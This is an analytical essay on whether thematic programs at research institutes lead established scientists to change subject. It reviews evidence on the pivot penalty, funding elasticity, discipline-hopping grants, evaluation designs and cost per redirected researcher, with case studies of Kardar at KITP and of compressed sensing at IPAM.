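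Scientists who switch topics do better on other measures. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive*, a 2026 inventory of the literature, summarizes a study by Yang (2025) of 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers, in which an increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made papers 39 percent more likely to be disruptive. Researchers usually call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. The result is compatible with a pivot penalty, because a paper can depart from earlier work and still attract few citations. The inventory also cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who report that highly disruptive papers increasingly fail to become highly cited. However, disruption scores are calculated from citations, so they are not an independent measure of value either.

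Scientists also choose when to pivot, and some may try a new subject when they have run out of ideas in the old one. Some high scores reflect only a small contribution to a colleague's paper, since every listed author counts. Comparing papers by the same researcher removes fixed differences in talent, but not differences in effort or timing.

To get around this, Hill and colleagues looked for events that push people off their subject. Using more than 13,000 retracted papers, they compared 146,744 researchers who had cited one before its retraction with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot rose by 2.5 percentage points relative to the second's, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Among the 16,413 who had cited a retracted paper more than once, the changes were 3.7 and 0.7 points. This is better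 evidence that moving itself lowers impact. But a retraction also damages work already built on the paper, which could lower researchers' hit rate even if they kept to their subject.

The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, commissioned one review of the 2024 version. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the finding but thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored. In the evaluation, the reviewer also suggests that the rewards of a pivot may come at a different time, that journals' preferences may have changed, and that fields might be a better unit than journals. Hill and colleagues have a fair answer on fields and at least a partial one on timing, since they found similar results when they counted citations over different periods. The point about benefits is harder to answer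 with their data.

For thematic programs, the main gap in this research is what happens after the first paper. The measure compares each paper with the previous three years, so a scientist who stays with a new subject soon stops pivoting. If the probabilist's next three years of papers all cited the three journals in the proportions 3, 4 and 12, another such paper would score 0. If her early papers on viruses are weaker than her work in probability, later ones might catch up, or they might never do so. Hill and colleagues leave open whether a researcher whose pivot fails should give up or persist, and a lasting change of subject depends on that decision.

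### The price of a new direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses biomedical scientists' responses to funding to estimate how strongly they resist moving to new topics, which a citation penalty does not measure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside funds for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse, and invites applications. For each call, Myers knew how much money was on offer, how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the topic, and who applied. He used this to estimate how much extra money made up for a given loss of similarity, after allowing for the competition each applicant expected. For example, if a distant call worth $4 million attracted a scientist as strongly as a close one worth $1 million, funding would have to quadruple to offset the extra distance.

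Fourfold is roughly what Myers found for a change of one standard deviation. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". In his online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A next project on a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys and one on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV are one standard deviation apart. Most people outside the field would say that the virologist had not changed subject.

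The similarity between scientists' work and a call for proposals affected their decision to apply far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Some of the reluctance to apply to less similar calls may be realistic, since a scientist who expects to lose to specialists has little reason to write a proposal.

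For a larger move, Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 percent. A 36-day visit to KITP costs the institute roughly $7,200 to $11,600, so $4 million would pay for about 350 to 550 visits. Including 36 days of a $180,000 salary, or about $18,000, raises the cost per visit to between $25,000 and $29,000 and reduces the number of visits to about 140 to 160. If even one visitor in 140 changed direction by 30 percent because of the visit, visiting programs would cost no more per change than grants.

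This comparison favors programs too much in some ways. The $4 million pays for years of research as well as the move. Biomedical scientists may also cost more to redirect than mathematicians, since a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000. Myers's estimate includes such expenses, along with habit, taste and specialized knowledge. The estimate also describes what scientists would accept in advance, whereas a visitor makes no commitment. Still, the gap is wide enough that a program with a low success rate could compare well with a grant.

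Grants do not seem to hold people in a new subject for long, either. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A five-week visit would have to work quite differently from a grant to have a longer effect, for instance by changing what the scientist finds interesting. However, Myers also found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost.

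### Help after the visit

Dashun Wang, who co-led the pivot study, told Physics World that institutions should "acknowledge the friction" and support people who change direction. He suggested funding, protected time, and partnerships with established scholars in the new field. These ideas are sensible, but neither his study nor Myers's tests whether such support keeps visitors in a new subject.

A return visit gives the scientist some uninterrupted time. The probabilist's two hours a week add up to about 100 hours a year. Nineteen nights at the institute, at 30 hours a week, would add about 80 more and cost the institute between $3,800 and $6,100. A fixed date also gives her a reason to finish the draft before she goes. Synthesis working groups are the nearest precedent, but they do not isolate the effect of coming back. After the visit, her students and her grant will still take up her time.

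A postdoc trained in virology would help her more during term, because they could keep the project moving while she teaches and would know the standard methods and assumptions that high-pivot papers tend to lack. A new doctoral student is riskier, especially one who also comes from another discipline. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations.

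The supervisor's standing also matters for the student. The same study offers suggestive evidence that a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline removes about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. If employers judge letters similarly, one from a famous probabilist will help a young virologist less than one from a virologist. The probabilist would be wise to share the supervision with her co-author. A postdoc is expensive, though, and the work may stop when the salary ends.

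A seed grant lets a scientist work on the new subject without taking time from a project that another funder has paid for, and gather the first results that a full proposal needs. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, gives grants for research on AI alignment. Ordinary grants seem to support work close to what a scientist already does. Hill and colleagues found that among papers from 2020, those with larger pivots were less likely to acknowledge a grant. But papers with a grant showed a pivot penalty just as papers without one did, so money alone probably does not replace missing expertise. Myers's results suggest that people may not stay in a subject after the money runs out, although the NIH calls paid for research on a topic and were not designed to help anyone learn a new one.

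Co-authors who stay in contact are the easiest source of help. The virologist can tell the probabilist in a short call that an assumption is wrong, and his name on the paper may reassure referees who don't know hers. Repeated contact may also make a switch more likely, as the co-authorship data suggest. On COVID-19 papers, teams were 28 percent larger than usual for their fields, and authors worked with new colleagues unusually often. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more impact, but in both groups, papers further from their authors' earlier work still had less. A good partner therefore probably improves a newcomer's work but doesn't fully offset the disadvantage of moving to a distant problem. The virologist also has his own students and grants, and may lose interest before the probabilist does.

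Of the four, a postdoc from the new field combined with a committed co-author addresses the most obstacles, because together they supply working hours and expertise. This judgment is based on what each obstacle seems to be, not on a trial. A funder with less money could start with a return visit for both co-authors at the same time.

### Paying scientists to change discipline

Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus. Britain has had schemes that come close. In 2004, for example, a computer scientist held a "discipline-hopping" fellowship from the Medical Research Council, according to the University of East Anglia's *MRC Discipline-hopping Fellowship*.

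The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), INI's principal sponsor, more recently ran a scheme for information and communication technologies (ICT). It invited ICT researchers to use their skills in another discipline, and researchers from other disciplines to learn ICT skills and apply them in their own fields. EPSRC paid 80 percent of the full cost. A computer scientist who starts to work on cells has taken up a new subject, but a biologist who learns machine learning and returns to the same cells has acquired only a new method. An evaluation that counted both as successful moves would be a poor measure of whether people change what they study.

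The Natural Environment Research Council made discipline-hopping awards in a round dated October 2022. NERC (2023) lists the holders, including researchers at Strathclyde, Birmingham, York and Manchester. Several of the project titles name only the scheme or the university, which suggests that universities may have divided the money among their own staff. An evaluator would have to find out who received the money before checking whether anyone changed disciplines permanently. Apparently nobody has published a study that follows discipline-hoppers' research for several years after their awards, in this scheme or the others.

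The closest evaluation concerns a larger scheme for interdisciplinary projects. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the British research councils, spent £65 million on 68 projects over two rounds. UKRI states that each project could cost between £200,000 and £1.2 million and last up to two years. In the second round, universities screened over 1,000 applications and forwarded 576, of which 32 won awards, according to UKRI's *CRCRM Evaluation Summary Report* (2026). That is under 6 percent of the applications that reached UKRI, so many researchers will have spent weeks planning interdisciplinary work that UKRI did not fund.

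Applicants nonetheless liked the scheme. In surveys with 1,742 responses, 90 percent agreed that it offered opportunities to interdisciplinary research that established schemes may disadvantage, and 84 percent agreed that it supported breakthrough or disruptive ideas and collaborations. The respondents had chosen to apply and were giving opinions about the scheme's purpose. Their answers show that researchers want such money, but not what the winners will study later. An interdisciplinary project also doesn't require anyone to leave their subject, since a chemist and a historian can each contribute what they already know. UKRI announced the first awards in June 2024, so what winners study three years after a two-year project can't be checked until 2029 at the earliest.

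## Studies of what participants work on afterwards

If a probabilist works mostly on viruses ten years after her visit, neither she nor the institute can know what she would have studied had she stayed at home, though she may well credit the program. An evaluator could make a reasonable estimate of the program's effect by comparing what each visitor published before it and for several years after it with the same records for similar scientists who did not attend. Few studies of research centers have all of these records, and apparently none has them for senior visitors to a thematic program.

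### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The share of a visitor's papers on the program's subject can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the visit. Organizers tend to propose subjects that are growing, so scientists who never attended will be moving into them too. The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the visitors' change:

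Effect = (V_after − V_before) − (C_after − C_before)

V is the average share of visitors' papers that are on the subject, and C is the same average for the comparison group. "Before" might cover the three years up to the program. "After" might cover the third to fifth years following it, by which time most papers drafted during the visit will have appeared.

In an invented example, visitors to a program on how viruses evolve devoted 20 percent of their papers to the subject before the program and 35 percent afterwards. In the comparison group, the share rose from 14 to 22 percent. The estimated effect is (35 − 20) − (22 − 14), or 7 percentage points. An institute that looked only at its own visitors would report a gain of 15 points.

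The estimate is right only if the visitors' share would have risen by the same 8 points without the program. Nobody can observe that, but an evaluator can check whether the two groups' shares changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If the visitors' share had already risen from 11 to 20 percent over the six years before the program, while the comparison group's stayed at 14, the organizers probably invited people who were already moving into the subject, and some of the 7 points would be a selection effect.

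This check does not work for newcomers. By definition they had published nothing on the subject, and their comparison group should consist of people who hadn't either. Both "before" shares are zero, so the formula reduces to V_after − C_after. If newcomers later devote 12 percent of their papers to viruses and the comparison group devotes 4 percent, the difference is 8 points, but some of it may come from an earlier interest in viruses that publication records don't show. The method is therefore weakest for the people whom a program on a neglected problem is most meant to attract.

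Different changes can also produce the same average. If the average share of papers on viruses rises 8 points among 100 newcomers, eight of them may have changed subject entirely, or all of them may now write roughly one paper in twelve on viruses. A funder who wants durable change should also count how many people pass a threshold, such as a quarter of their papers on the new subject, and set that threshold before seeing the results.

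### One institute, before and after

The National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS), an NSF-funded center at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, carried out one of the few studies that compare established scientists' publications before and after they joined a center's activities. Its synthesis working groups typically have 10 to 12 members, who meet two to four times over two years for three to five days each time. The study, *Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities* (Bishop, 2013), followed 46 faculty members from six groups that began in 2009. Of these, 32 (70 percent) had tenure before they joined. The median member had earned a doctorate in 1995 and attended three meetings.

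Bishop, who worked at NIMBioS, collected each person's publications for 2007–2008 and 2010–2011 from the Web of Science database. She estimated how membership of a group changed several yearly counts, allowing for gender, tenure, year of doctorate, whether the person was a social scientist, and the previous year's output. The p-value is the probability of finding a change at least as large as the one estimated if membership made no difference.

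| Yearly count per person | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | +40% | 0.006 |
| Co-authors' institutions | +45% | 0.002 |
| Co-authors' countries | +21% | 0.042 |
| Papers | not significant | 0.963 |
| Subject categories | not significant | 0.736 |

Members wrote with more people, at more universities and in more countries, but they did not publish noticeably more papers or publish in more subjects. Similarly, the political scientists whose conference was cancelled lost some collaborations but published about as much as before.

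The rise in co-authors is hard to interpret, despite its small p-value. Without a comparison group, any general growth in team size between the two periods counts as an effect of NIMBioS. But a 40 percent rise over three years is almost 12 percent a year, which seems too fast for a background trend alone. A more likely explanation is that the groups published together. A member who normally writes with ten people a year gains up to eleven new co-authors from a single paper by a group of twelve. Such a paper is a real collaboration, but the group may not work together again.

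The study also ends too early to show lasting change. The six groups first met between April and July 2009 and last met between November 2010 and September 2011, with four still meeting in 2011. Bishop's "after" period therefore mostly covers what members published while their groups were active. Only members' work from 2014 or later could show a lasting change.

Of the 96 participants in the six groups, Bishop studied the 46 who were faculty members, attended in person, stayed until their group ended and did not help run NIMBioS. Leaving out the dropouts favors the institute, because people who lose interest in a subject are likely to leave a group that studies it. Even so, the number of subject categories did not rise significantly.

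That result doesn't rule out changes of subject. Web of Science assigns each journal to one or more of about 250 categories, and Bishop counted the categories in which a person published each year. If the probabilist published only in probability before joining and only in virology afterwards, her count would be one in both periods, although she had changed subject completely. A colleague who continued his old work and added one paper in a journal in a new category would show an increase. The measure detects broadening, but a funder who wants people to move into a subject needs to know which categories they left and entered.

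Bishop's figures for the whole group show what may be a small shift toward the area where mathematics meets biology, which NIMBioS exists to promote. Ecology's share of the members' papers fell from 45 to 39 percent, evolutionary biology's from 16 to 10 percent, and genetics' from 7 to 2 percent. General biology rose from 13 to 18 percent, and mathematical and computational biology from 5 to 9 percent. However, the shares come from 276 papers before and 272 after, or about six per person in each period. The rise in mathematical and computational biology amounts to roughly ten papers, which two or three productive people could have written.

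The published article, *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014), is more positive. It reports a "moderate positive effect" on publication and explains this as publishing in new fields. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the statistical result for subject categories. It may rest on the interviews, in which members described publishing in journals that were new to them. But Bishop had invited members whose publications or collaborations had changed most, and six agreed to be interviewed. She used the Success Case Method, a technique from business that is meant to find out how a success came about but can't measure how common success was.

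The interviews are more useful to organizers. Successful members praised a welcoming atmosphere, a single clear leader and splitting into sub-groups. The least successful case involved poor organization, the wrong people and leaders who did not follow through. In her 2013 presentation, Bishop said the next steps were to add a comparison group, cover a longer period and include more participants.

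### Studies with a comparison group

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) brings groups of researchers together for meetings over many years. It pays for the meetings and some small grants, while other funders pay for most of the research. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) studied CIFAR's program on gravity and the extreme universe, which began in 1985 and had involved 93 researchers by May 2022. For comparison, it paired each member with the most similar of the 26,177 people who had written papers with members, based on number of publications, year of first publication and number of co-authors.

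By 2022 almost every CIFAR member had published with many of the others, while the comparison scientists had far fewer links among themselves. Members' papers from 1996 to 2021 averaged 95.8 citations, compared with 64 for the comparison group. Members' papers had 3.63 times the average number of citations for their field, year and type of document, and the comparison papers had 2.78 times the average. But far more patents cited the comparison group's work (1,074) than the members' work (191).

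The difference between the networks is weak evidence of the program's effect. Some of the program's founders had worked together before it began, and they brought in the others. A computer picked the 93 comparison scientists for their publication counts, and they were scattered around the world with no particular reason to know one another. Any group of colleagues who chose each other would have closer links than these scientists. A fairer comparison would use another group of cosmologists who already worked together but had no such program.

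Buehler and colleagues matched members with comparison scientists using totals for each person's whole career, including the decades after a member joined. If the program helped a member publish 50 extra papers, this method would pair that member with someone who published as many in total without its help, hiding part of the program's effect. Matching on each member's record up to the year of joining would avoid this, but it still wouldn't account for CIFAR's reasons for choosing them, which probably included signs of promise not reflected in publication counts. The comparison scientists had also worked with members, and about 15 percent of the papers examined belonged to both groups, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

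Two of the three authors had worked at CIFAR, and the third at Elsevier, which supplied the data. All three had left these jobs by the time they wrote the paper, and they received no funding for it.

Most importantly, the study does not record what anyone worked on, so a network of lifelong cosmologists would look the same as one in which half the members had come from particle physics. The founders set out to bring together cosmology, particle physics and gravitational theory, which were then separate fields. An evaluator could therefore use the same publication records to check whether particle physicists published more cosmology after joining than similar particle physicists elsewhere. The comparison group would be essential because those fields have grown closer everywhere since 1985.

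CVs are another possible source. *Faculty publication productivity, collaboration, and grants velocity* (2008) used them to compare scientists in a program of multidisciplinary centers mandated by the US Congress with scientists outside it. The affiliated scientists collaborated more, which raised their output, but they obtained grants more slowly, and this may have offset the gain. That study didn't examine what subjects the scientists worked on either. But a CV often lists the titles of grants and doctoral students' theses, so it could show whether a visitor later brought other people and money into a subject, which a database of papers would largely miss.

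Hackett and colleagues examined the subjects of papers rather than those of individual researchers. They analyzed 1,526 papers from two American synthesis centers, one for ecology and one for evolutionary biology, and nearly 400,000 papers from related and general journals. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify 152 topics in the titles, abstracts and keywords. They then measured how many topics each paper combined and how far apart those topics were.

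Papers from the synthesis centers combined an average of 6.75 topics, compared with 6.18 in other papers. Adjusting for the number of authors, institutions and references, along with other factors, reduced the gap to about 0.2 topics. The topics in the centers' papers were also closer together, with an average distance of 0.417 compared with 0.461. The groups seem to have combined slightly more topics than usual, but more closely related ones. This fits the Harvard trial, in which sharing a room mainly helped pairs from the same clinical area.

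The centers' papers averaged 82.7 citations, nearly twice the average of 42.9 for the others. Papers with more varied topics tended to have fewer citations once Hackett and colleagues allowed for team size and other factors, so topical variety doesn't explain the difference.

A paper can cover seven topics without any of its authors changing subject, if each writes the part they know. A probabilist who moved to virology would write ordinary virology papers, with no more topics than anyone else's. Finding people who had moved would require following each author through the years before and after the group. The topic model could do this well, since it is based on the words of the papers and would be less error-prone than Bishop's journal categories.

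### Exit surveys and later behavior

Institutes usually ask visitors what they thought of the program as they leave. David Eisenbud, then director of the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI), now called SLMath, wrote in an MSRI newsletter that exit surveys "generally see great satisfaction". There is no reason to doubt this, but a scientist who has just spent ten weeks in a pleasant building in the Berkeley hills, with no teaching, will probably rate the program highly whether or not she ever returns to its subject. An institute can learn from exit surveys that the tutorials were too hard, but the surveys are done too early to show what participants work on three years later.

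MSRI has also followed people for longer, but they were postdocs. SLMath's *Our Mission* links to evaluation reports on postdoctoral fellows and on an undergraduate program, but to none on senior members. The latest postdoc report it lists, MSRI's *Evaluation of the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program 2009-2016* (2019), is based on a survey of all 204 fellows from those years. Of the 139 who replied, 87.8 percent said they were still in the field they had pursued at MSRI.

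Unlike newcomers, most of these fellows were probably not changing subject when they stayed in the program's field. They had applied to programs in their own fields, on average 1.4 years after finishing their doctorates, so the figure mainly shows that young mathematicians continued in the direction they had already chosen. Because 65 people did not answer, the true share could be anywhere from 60 percent, if none of them stayed in the field, to 92 percent, if all of them did.

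Only 59.2 percent of respondents from the 2004–2009 cohorts had said the same. MSRI finished that earlier report in the fall of 2009, when many of those fellows had had little time to leave their field, so one would expect a higher percentage of them to have stayed. The wording of the question may explain why the percentage was so much lower. MSRI acknowledges that it introduced new ambiguities while trying to remove those in the earlier survey. The difference is therefore not good evidence that fellows became more likely to stay in their field.

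The next survey covered the 220 fellows from 2016 to 2023. McClain, in *Evaluating MSRI's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program 2016-2023*, reports that 154 replied and that 81 percent of fellows rated the experience as excellent or very good. Fellows were also asked how far MSRI had helped them develop new research directions. This is closer to what a funder wants to know, but to answer it fellows had to judge what they would have done without MSRI, which they can't observe. The evaluators also had to look up new addresses for 74 people, which produced 36 of the 154 responses. Without those 36, the response rate would have been about 54 percent instead of 70. A study based on publications would not depend on replies.

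Reviews of whole institutes are broader still. The National Research Council's *U.S. Research Institutes in the Mathematical Sciences* (1999) relied on its committee's experience and on comments the committee invited. It describes senior visitors as completing projects and finding collaborators, and mentions a shift of focus mainly for younger researchers. One correspondent, who had spent about 25 days at MSRI over three visits, said that conversations with colleagues there had a major effect on the correspondent's first paper in a new field. But the correspondent also described the interest in that field as already "emerging" at the time, so the visits may have mattered a great deal without causing the change.

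NSF asks the institutes it funds for a lot of information. For the year to August 2018, NIMBioS submitted a 173-page report, according to NIMBioS's *Major Accomplishments*. But NSF's *Mathematical Sciences Research Institutes*, the call for proposals under which the institutes compete, does not list redirecting established scientists among its aims. The aims include advancing mathematical research, increasing its impact on other disciplines and expanding the pool of people who do it, all of which an institute could achieve with visitors who never changed subject.

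The funder's own review is no more specific about what visitors work on afterwards. NSF's *DMS COV 2020 Final Report* (2020), written by an outside committee, concluded that the Division of Mathematical Sciences was fulfilling its mission, which includes supporting institutes. That judgment covers a division that handles more than 3,000 proposals a year, so visitors' later work is only a small part of it.

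The Isaac Newton Institute's *Annual Report 2018-2019* gives the age groups, gender balance and British share of each program's participants, alongside an account by the organizers. These accounts are informative about the mathematics, but the organizers wrote them soon after their programs ended. The organizers of one program acknowledged this, writing that "the true signal of success" would be the progress in coming years. Their 81 participants, who took part in the fall of 2018, came in roughly equal numbers from constructive quantum field theory, which puts theories of particle physics on a rigorous footing, and from the study of stochastic partial differential equations, which describe systems subject to random noise.

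Eight years later, that program would be a good one to study. An evaluator could count how many participants from each subject have since published on the other, and compare them with specialists of similar age and record who did not attend. Because the two subjects had developed separately for a long time, a move from one to the other should be fairly easy to recognize. KITP and the Simons Institute have run many programs that could be studied the same way. It is unclear whether either has tracked what its senior visitors worked on afterwards.

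### Near misses, lotteries and the programs of 2020

MSRI says its most difficult problem is not knowing what fellows would otherwise have done, and proposes using people on the waiting list as a comparison group. This is a good idea for postdocs, since MSRI has about ten applicants for each place. It could also work for senior scientists at institutes such as KITP, which has more applicants than places. Applicants who narrowly missed a place should resemble those who narrowly got one, including in their curiosity about the subject, since both groups chose to apply.

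Organizers would have to record a ranking at the time, since nobody can reliably reconstruct one years later. The comparison would also provide no information about the key participants, but nearly all of them are insiders.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose 15 percent of newcomers who were narrowly admitted were still working on the subject three years later, compared with 5 percent of those who were narrowly rejected. A study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each program has three or four newcomers just above the admission line and as many just below it, the study would need about 40 programs. KITP alone could supply that many in about four years, and two institutes of its size could do so in about two years.

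A lottery would give more convincing evidence. Organizers could list twice as many newcomers as there are places and invite half of them at random. They would give up very little if they listed only people they would be glad to have. Some of those invited would decline, and leaving them out would bring back the selection effect, since people who decline are probably less interested. The evaluator therefore has to compare everyone invited with everyone on the list who was not. If only half accept, a 10-point effect on those who attend becomes a 5-point difference between the groups, and the study needs about 430 people in each group instead of 140. To reduce this problem, organizers should ask people before the draw whether they could come.

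The pandemic produced a rougher, unplanned comparison. According to MSRI's *2020-21 Annual Report*, the institute let the organizers of three programs choose in 2020 between running a mostly online program, with a month together in person later, and only mentoring the postdocs, then applying again for a full program in 2024 or later. Two programs chose the first option and one chose the second, so the senior mathematicians due to attend that program lost their semester together.

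An evaluator could compare what invitees to the cancelled program have published since with the work of people who attended similar programs before 2020. The pandemic disrupted everyone's research, so each group would need its own comparison group of uninvited mathematicians from the same years. A bigger difficulty is that the organizers chose their format, and one cancelled program in one branch of mathematics might be unusual. Other institutes must have cancelled or postponed programs at the same time, and pooling their invitation lists would make the study much stronger. More than five years have passed, so the papers needed for a three-year follow-up already exist.

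These studies also need a fair way to decide whether a paper is on the program's subject. Specialists could label a few hundred papers without knowing who had attended, and a text classifier trained on their labels could sort the rest. The evaluator should define the subject in advance, since the breadth of the definition affects how many people seem to have moved into it.

### The cost of one additional researcher

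With an estimate of this kind, a funder can work out what a program paid for each scientist who changed subject because of it:

Cost per additional researcher = C / (N × (p₁ − p₀))

C is the program's cost, N is the number of newcomers, p₁ is the share of newcomers who stay with the subject, and p₀ is the share who would have taken it up without the program. The estimate of p₀ has to come from the comparison group.

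In the invented ten-week program at KITP's rates, two of 13 newcomers stayed with the subject, so p₁ is about 15 percent. Crediting the program with both gave a cost of $190,000 to $300,000 per change. If 5 percent of similar scientists would have moved anyway, the program produced only about 1.35 additional researchers, at $280,000 to $445,000 each. If 10 percent would have, the cost rises to $540,000 to $860,000 each. In a popular subject, where p₀ is high, many newcomers could stay with it even if the program changed almost nobody's direction.

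These figures attribute the cost of the whole program to the newcomers. A funder who adds places for newcomers to a program that would run anyway should count only the extra cost of those places. If a 36-day visit costs $7,200 to $11,600 and, as before, 5 percent would have moved anyway, each additional researcher who moves costs about $69,000 to $112,000. Including the salary that the home university pays during the visit raises that to between $240,000 and $280,000.

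These figures are unreliable if they come from a single program. Two out of 13 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 45 percent for the true rate. At 45 percent, with p₀ at 5 percent, the whole program would cost only $72,000 to $114,000 per additional researcher. At 2 percent, fewer newcomers would stay with the subject than would have taken it up without the program, so spending more on such programs would not add any researchers.

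## Careers and fields said to have turned at a program

Institutes that argue their programs change what scientists work on usually tell stories about particular people. Readers can check some of these stories against those people's dated papers, interviews and memoirs. A program deserves credit only for what would not have happened without it, so it matters what the scientists were already working on when they arrived.

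### Mehran Kardar and biology

Mehran Kardar, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became known for his work in statistical physics, which derives the behavior of large systems from the random behavior of their parts. That work includes the Kardar-Parisi-Zhang equation, which describes how a randomly growing surface develops. He later found research questions in biology, and in a profile published by KITP (2018) he credits this "in part" to KITP.

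One of his visits, along with his work with Leonid Mirny, led to an MIT graduate course on statistical physics in biology. The course links to many KITP seminars, and anyone can follow it online. Building a course on a new subject takes a professor months and brings students into the subject, so the course is close to the hardest outcome on the ladder.

How far KITP caused the move is much less clear. The institute gives no date for the visit and names none of Kardar's papers on biology. His publication list would settle part of the question by showing whether biology already took up a growing share of his papers before the visit. If it did, his move was already under way when he arrived. KITP also describes him as one of "the many" statistical physicists who find their questions in biology, so he might well have made the move without going to Santa Barbara. Most likely, KITP gave him problems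 and partners for a move that much of his field was making.

The profile also links a student's change of field to a 2008 KITP program that Kardar co-organized on fluctuation-induced interactions, which are forces that arise from random fluctuations in whatever lies between two objects. According to KITP, the program inspired Kardar's graduate student Sahand Jamal Rahi, who went on to biophysics and was about to start his own laboratory in Lausanne in 2018. The change lasted, but Rahi was still choosing a subject and did not have to give up an established one, as a senior scientist would.

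The profile appears in KITP's *Exploring New Frontiers* (2018), an impact report with a section called "Why Invest?" and several pages on donors. In the opening letter, Bildsten (2018) thanks the institute's "extraordinary benefactors". One of them, Gus Gurley, endowed a chair in theoretical physics and biology, and says in the report that he is keenly interested in where the two fields meet. Kardar's account may be entirely accurate, but the report's compilers had more reason to choose a grateful physicist who had taken up biology than one who had enjoyed his stay and gone back to his old problems.

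### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than it has values. An image of *N* pixels would ordinarily need *N* measurements, but most images can be described as a sum of suitable basic patterns in which only a small number *K* of the *N* coefficients matter. Let *x* be the list of coefficients. Each measurement adds them up with different random weights, so the results are *y* = Φ*x*, where each row of Φ contains the weights for one measurement. With fewer than *N* measurements, infinitely many lists fit the results. Finding the one with the fewest nonzero entries would take far too long, so a computer instead finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, |*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|, which it can do quickly. According to *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count*, in What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences, this is almost always the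 right answer if the number of measurements is roughly *K* log(*N*/*K*), which is on the order of 7,000 for an image with a million pixels and a thousand coefficients that matter. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), fewer measurements mean that a patient has to lie still for less time.

The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), ran a program on related mathematics from September 7 to December 17, 2004, according to IPAM's *Multiscale Geometry and Analysis in High Dimensions* (2004). IPAM's *Sparse Representations* (2007) describes a talk at the program's second workshop in which Emmanuel Candès presented "pathbreaking work" he had done with the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao "during the program".

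The participants say the collaboration began months earlier. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers at the University of Wisconsin had asked Candès, then at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), to help them speed up MRI scans. *Fill in the Blanks* dates his discovery to February 2004, when he was experimenting with a standard test image. He had hoped to improve a poor reconstruction and instead recovered the image exactly. The radiologists he worked with suspected him of fudging the result.

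Candès had begun to work out an explanation but was stuck. He and Tao had children at the same preschool, and he mentioned the problem one morning at drop-off. Tao told the Los Angeles Times for *MacArthur fellow Emmanuel Candès uses little bits of data* (2017) that he had thought it sounded mathematically impossible and had gone home to prove it. He failed, and within a few days he had helped Candès get past the obstacle.

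*Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candès, Romberg and Tao, 2004) already proved that the method works for one important kind of measurement. The paper is dated June 10, 2004, three months before the program opened, so the program cannot have started the collaboration. Candès and Tao do thank IPAM for "warm hospitality", but they may have added this later, since they put the paper online only in September. If the thanks date from June, an earlier stay at IPAM might explain why Candès, a Caltech professor, was using the same preschool as Tao, who was at UCLA.

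IPAM's claim makes more sense for the papers that followed. The first, Candes and Tao (2006), extended the theory to many kinds of random measurement. The journal received it on November 1, 2004, eight weeks after the program opened and nine days after the workshop ended on October 23 (IPAM, *MGA Workshop II*, 2004). The two then applied their techniques to error-correcting codes, which protect messages from transmission errors, and submitted that paper in December. According to IPAM, this work followed discussions with computer scientists at the program. It is the best evidence that the program took their research in a new direction. Tao (2025) recalled that he "participated extensively" and that his exchanges there with Candès and Justin Romberg led to several foundational papers, which fits these dates if he meant the later papers.

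The main figures were hardly newcomers. Candès was one of the program's seven organizers, as was David Donoho, the Stanford statistician who had taught him. In an autobiography for the Shaw Prize, Donoho traces his interest to a job in oil exploration at 21, when he saw engineers recover seismic signals from very incomplete data. He set out his own version of the theory in *Compressed Sensing* (Donoho 2004), a report dated September 14, a week after the program opened, so he must have done nearly all the work beforehand. Tao came closest to being a newcomer, but he told Communications of the ACM that the problem lay in two areas he already knew well, Fourier analysis and random matrices. He also worked on the same campus as IPAM, so he could take part without leaving home.

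Tao's interest lasted for some years. He and Candès went on to study how to fill in a large table, such as one of customers' film ratings, from a few known entries, a problem that has much in common with compressed sensing. By 2025, Tao's NSF-funded research was about patterns in long sequences of numbers, according to NBC News, and Candès had turned to why many scientific findings are hard to reproduce. Both had done what they set out to do, so the program didn't fail, but the episode was closer to a long and very productive project than to a permanent change of subject.

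The program may have had more influence on people who wanted to use the method. According to IPAM, Michael Lustig heard the opening tutorials, went back to Stanford and made an MRI scanner 50 percent faster with no visible loss of quality. Felix Herrmann, a geoscientist who stayed for the entire program, used the same ideas to improve seismic imaging. Lustig apparently needed only the tutorials, and both men applied the new method to subjects they already worked on.

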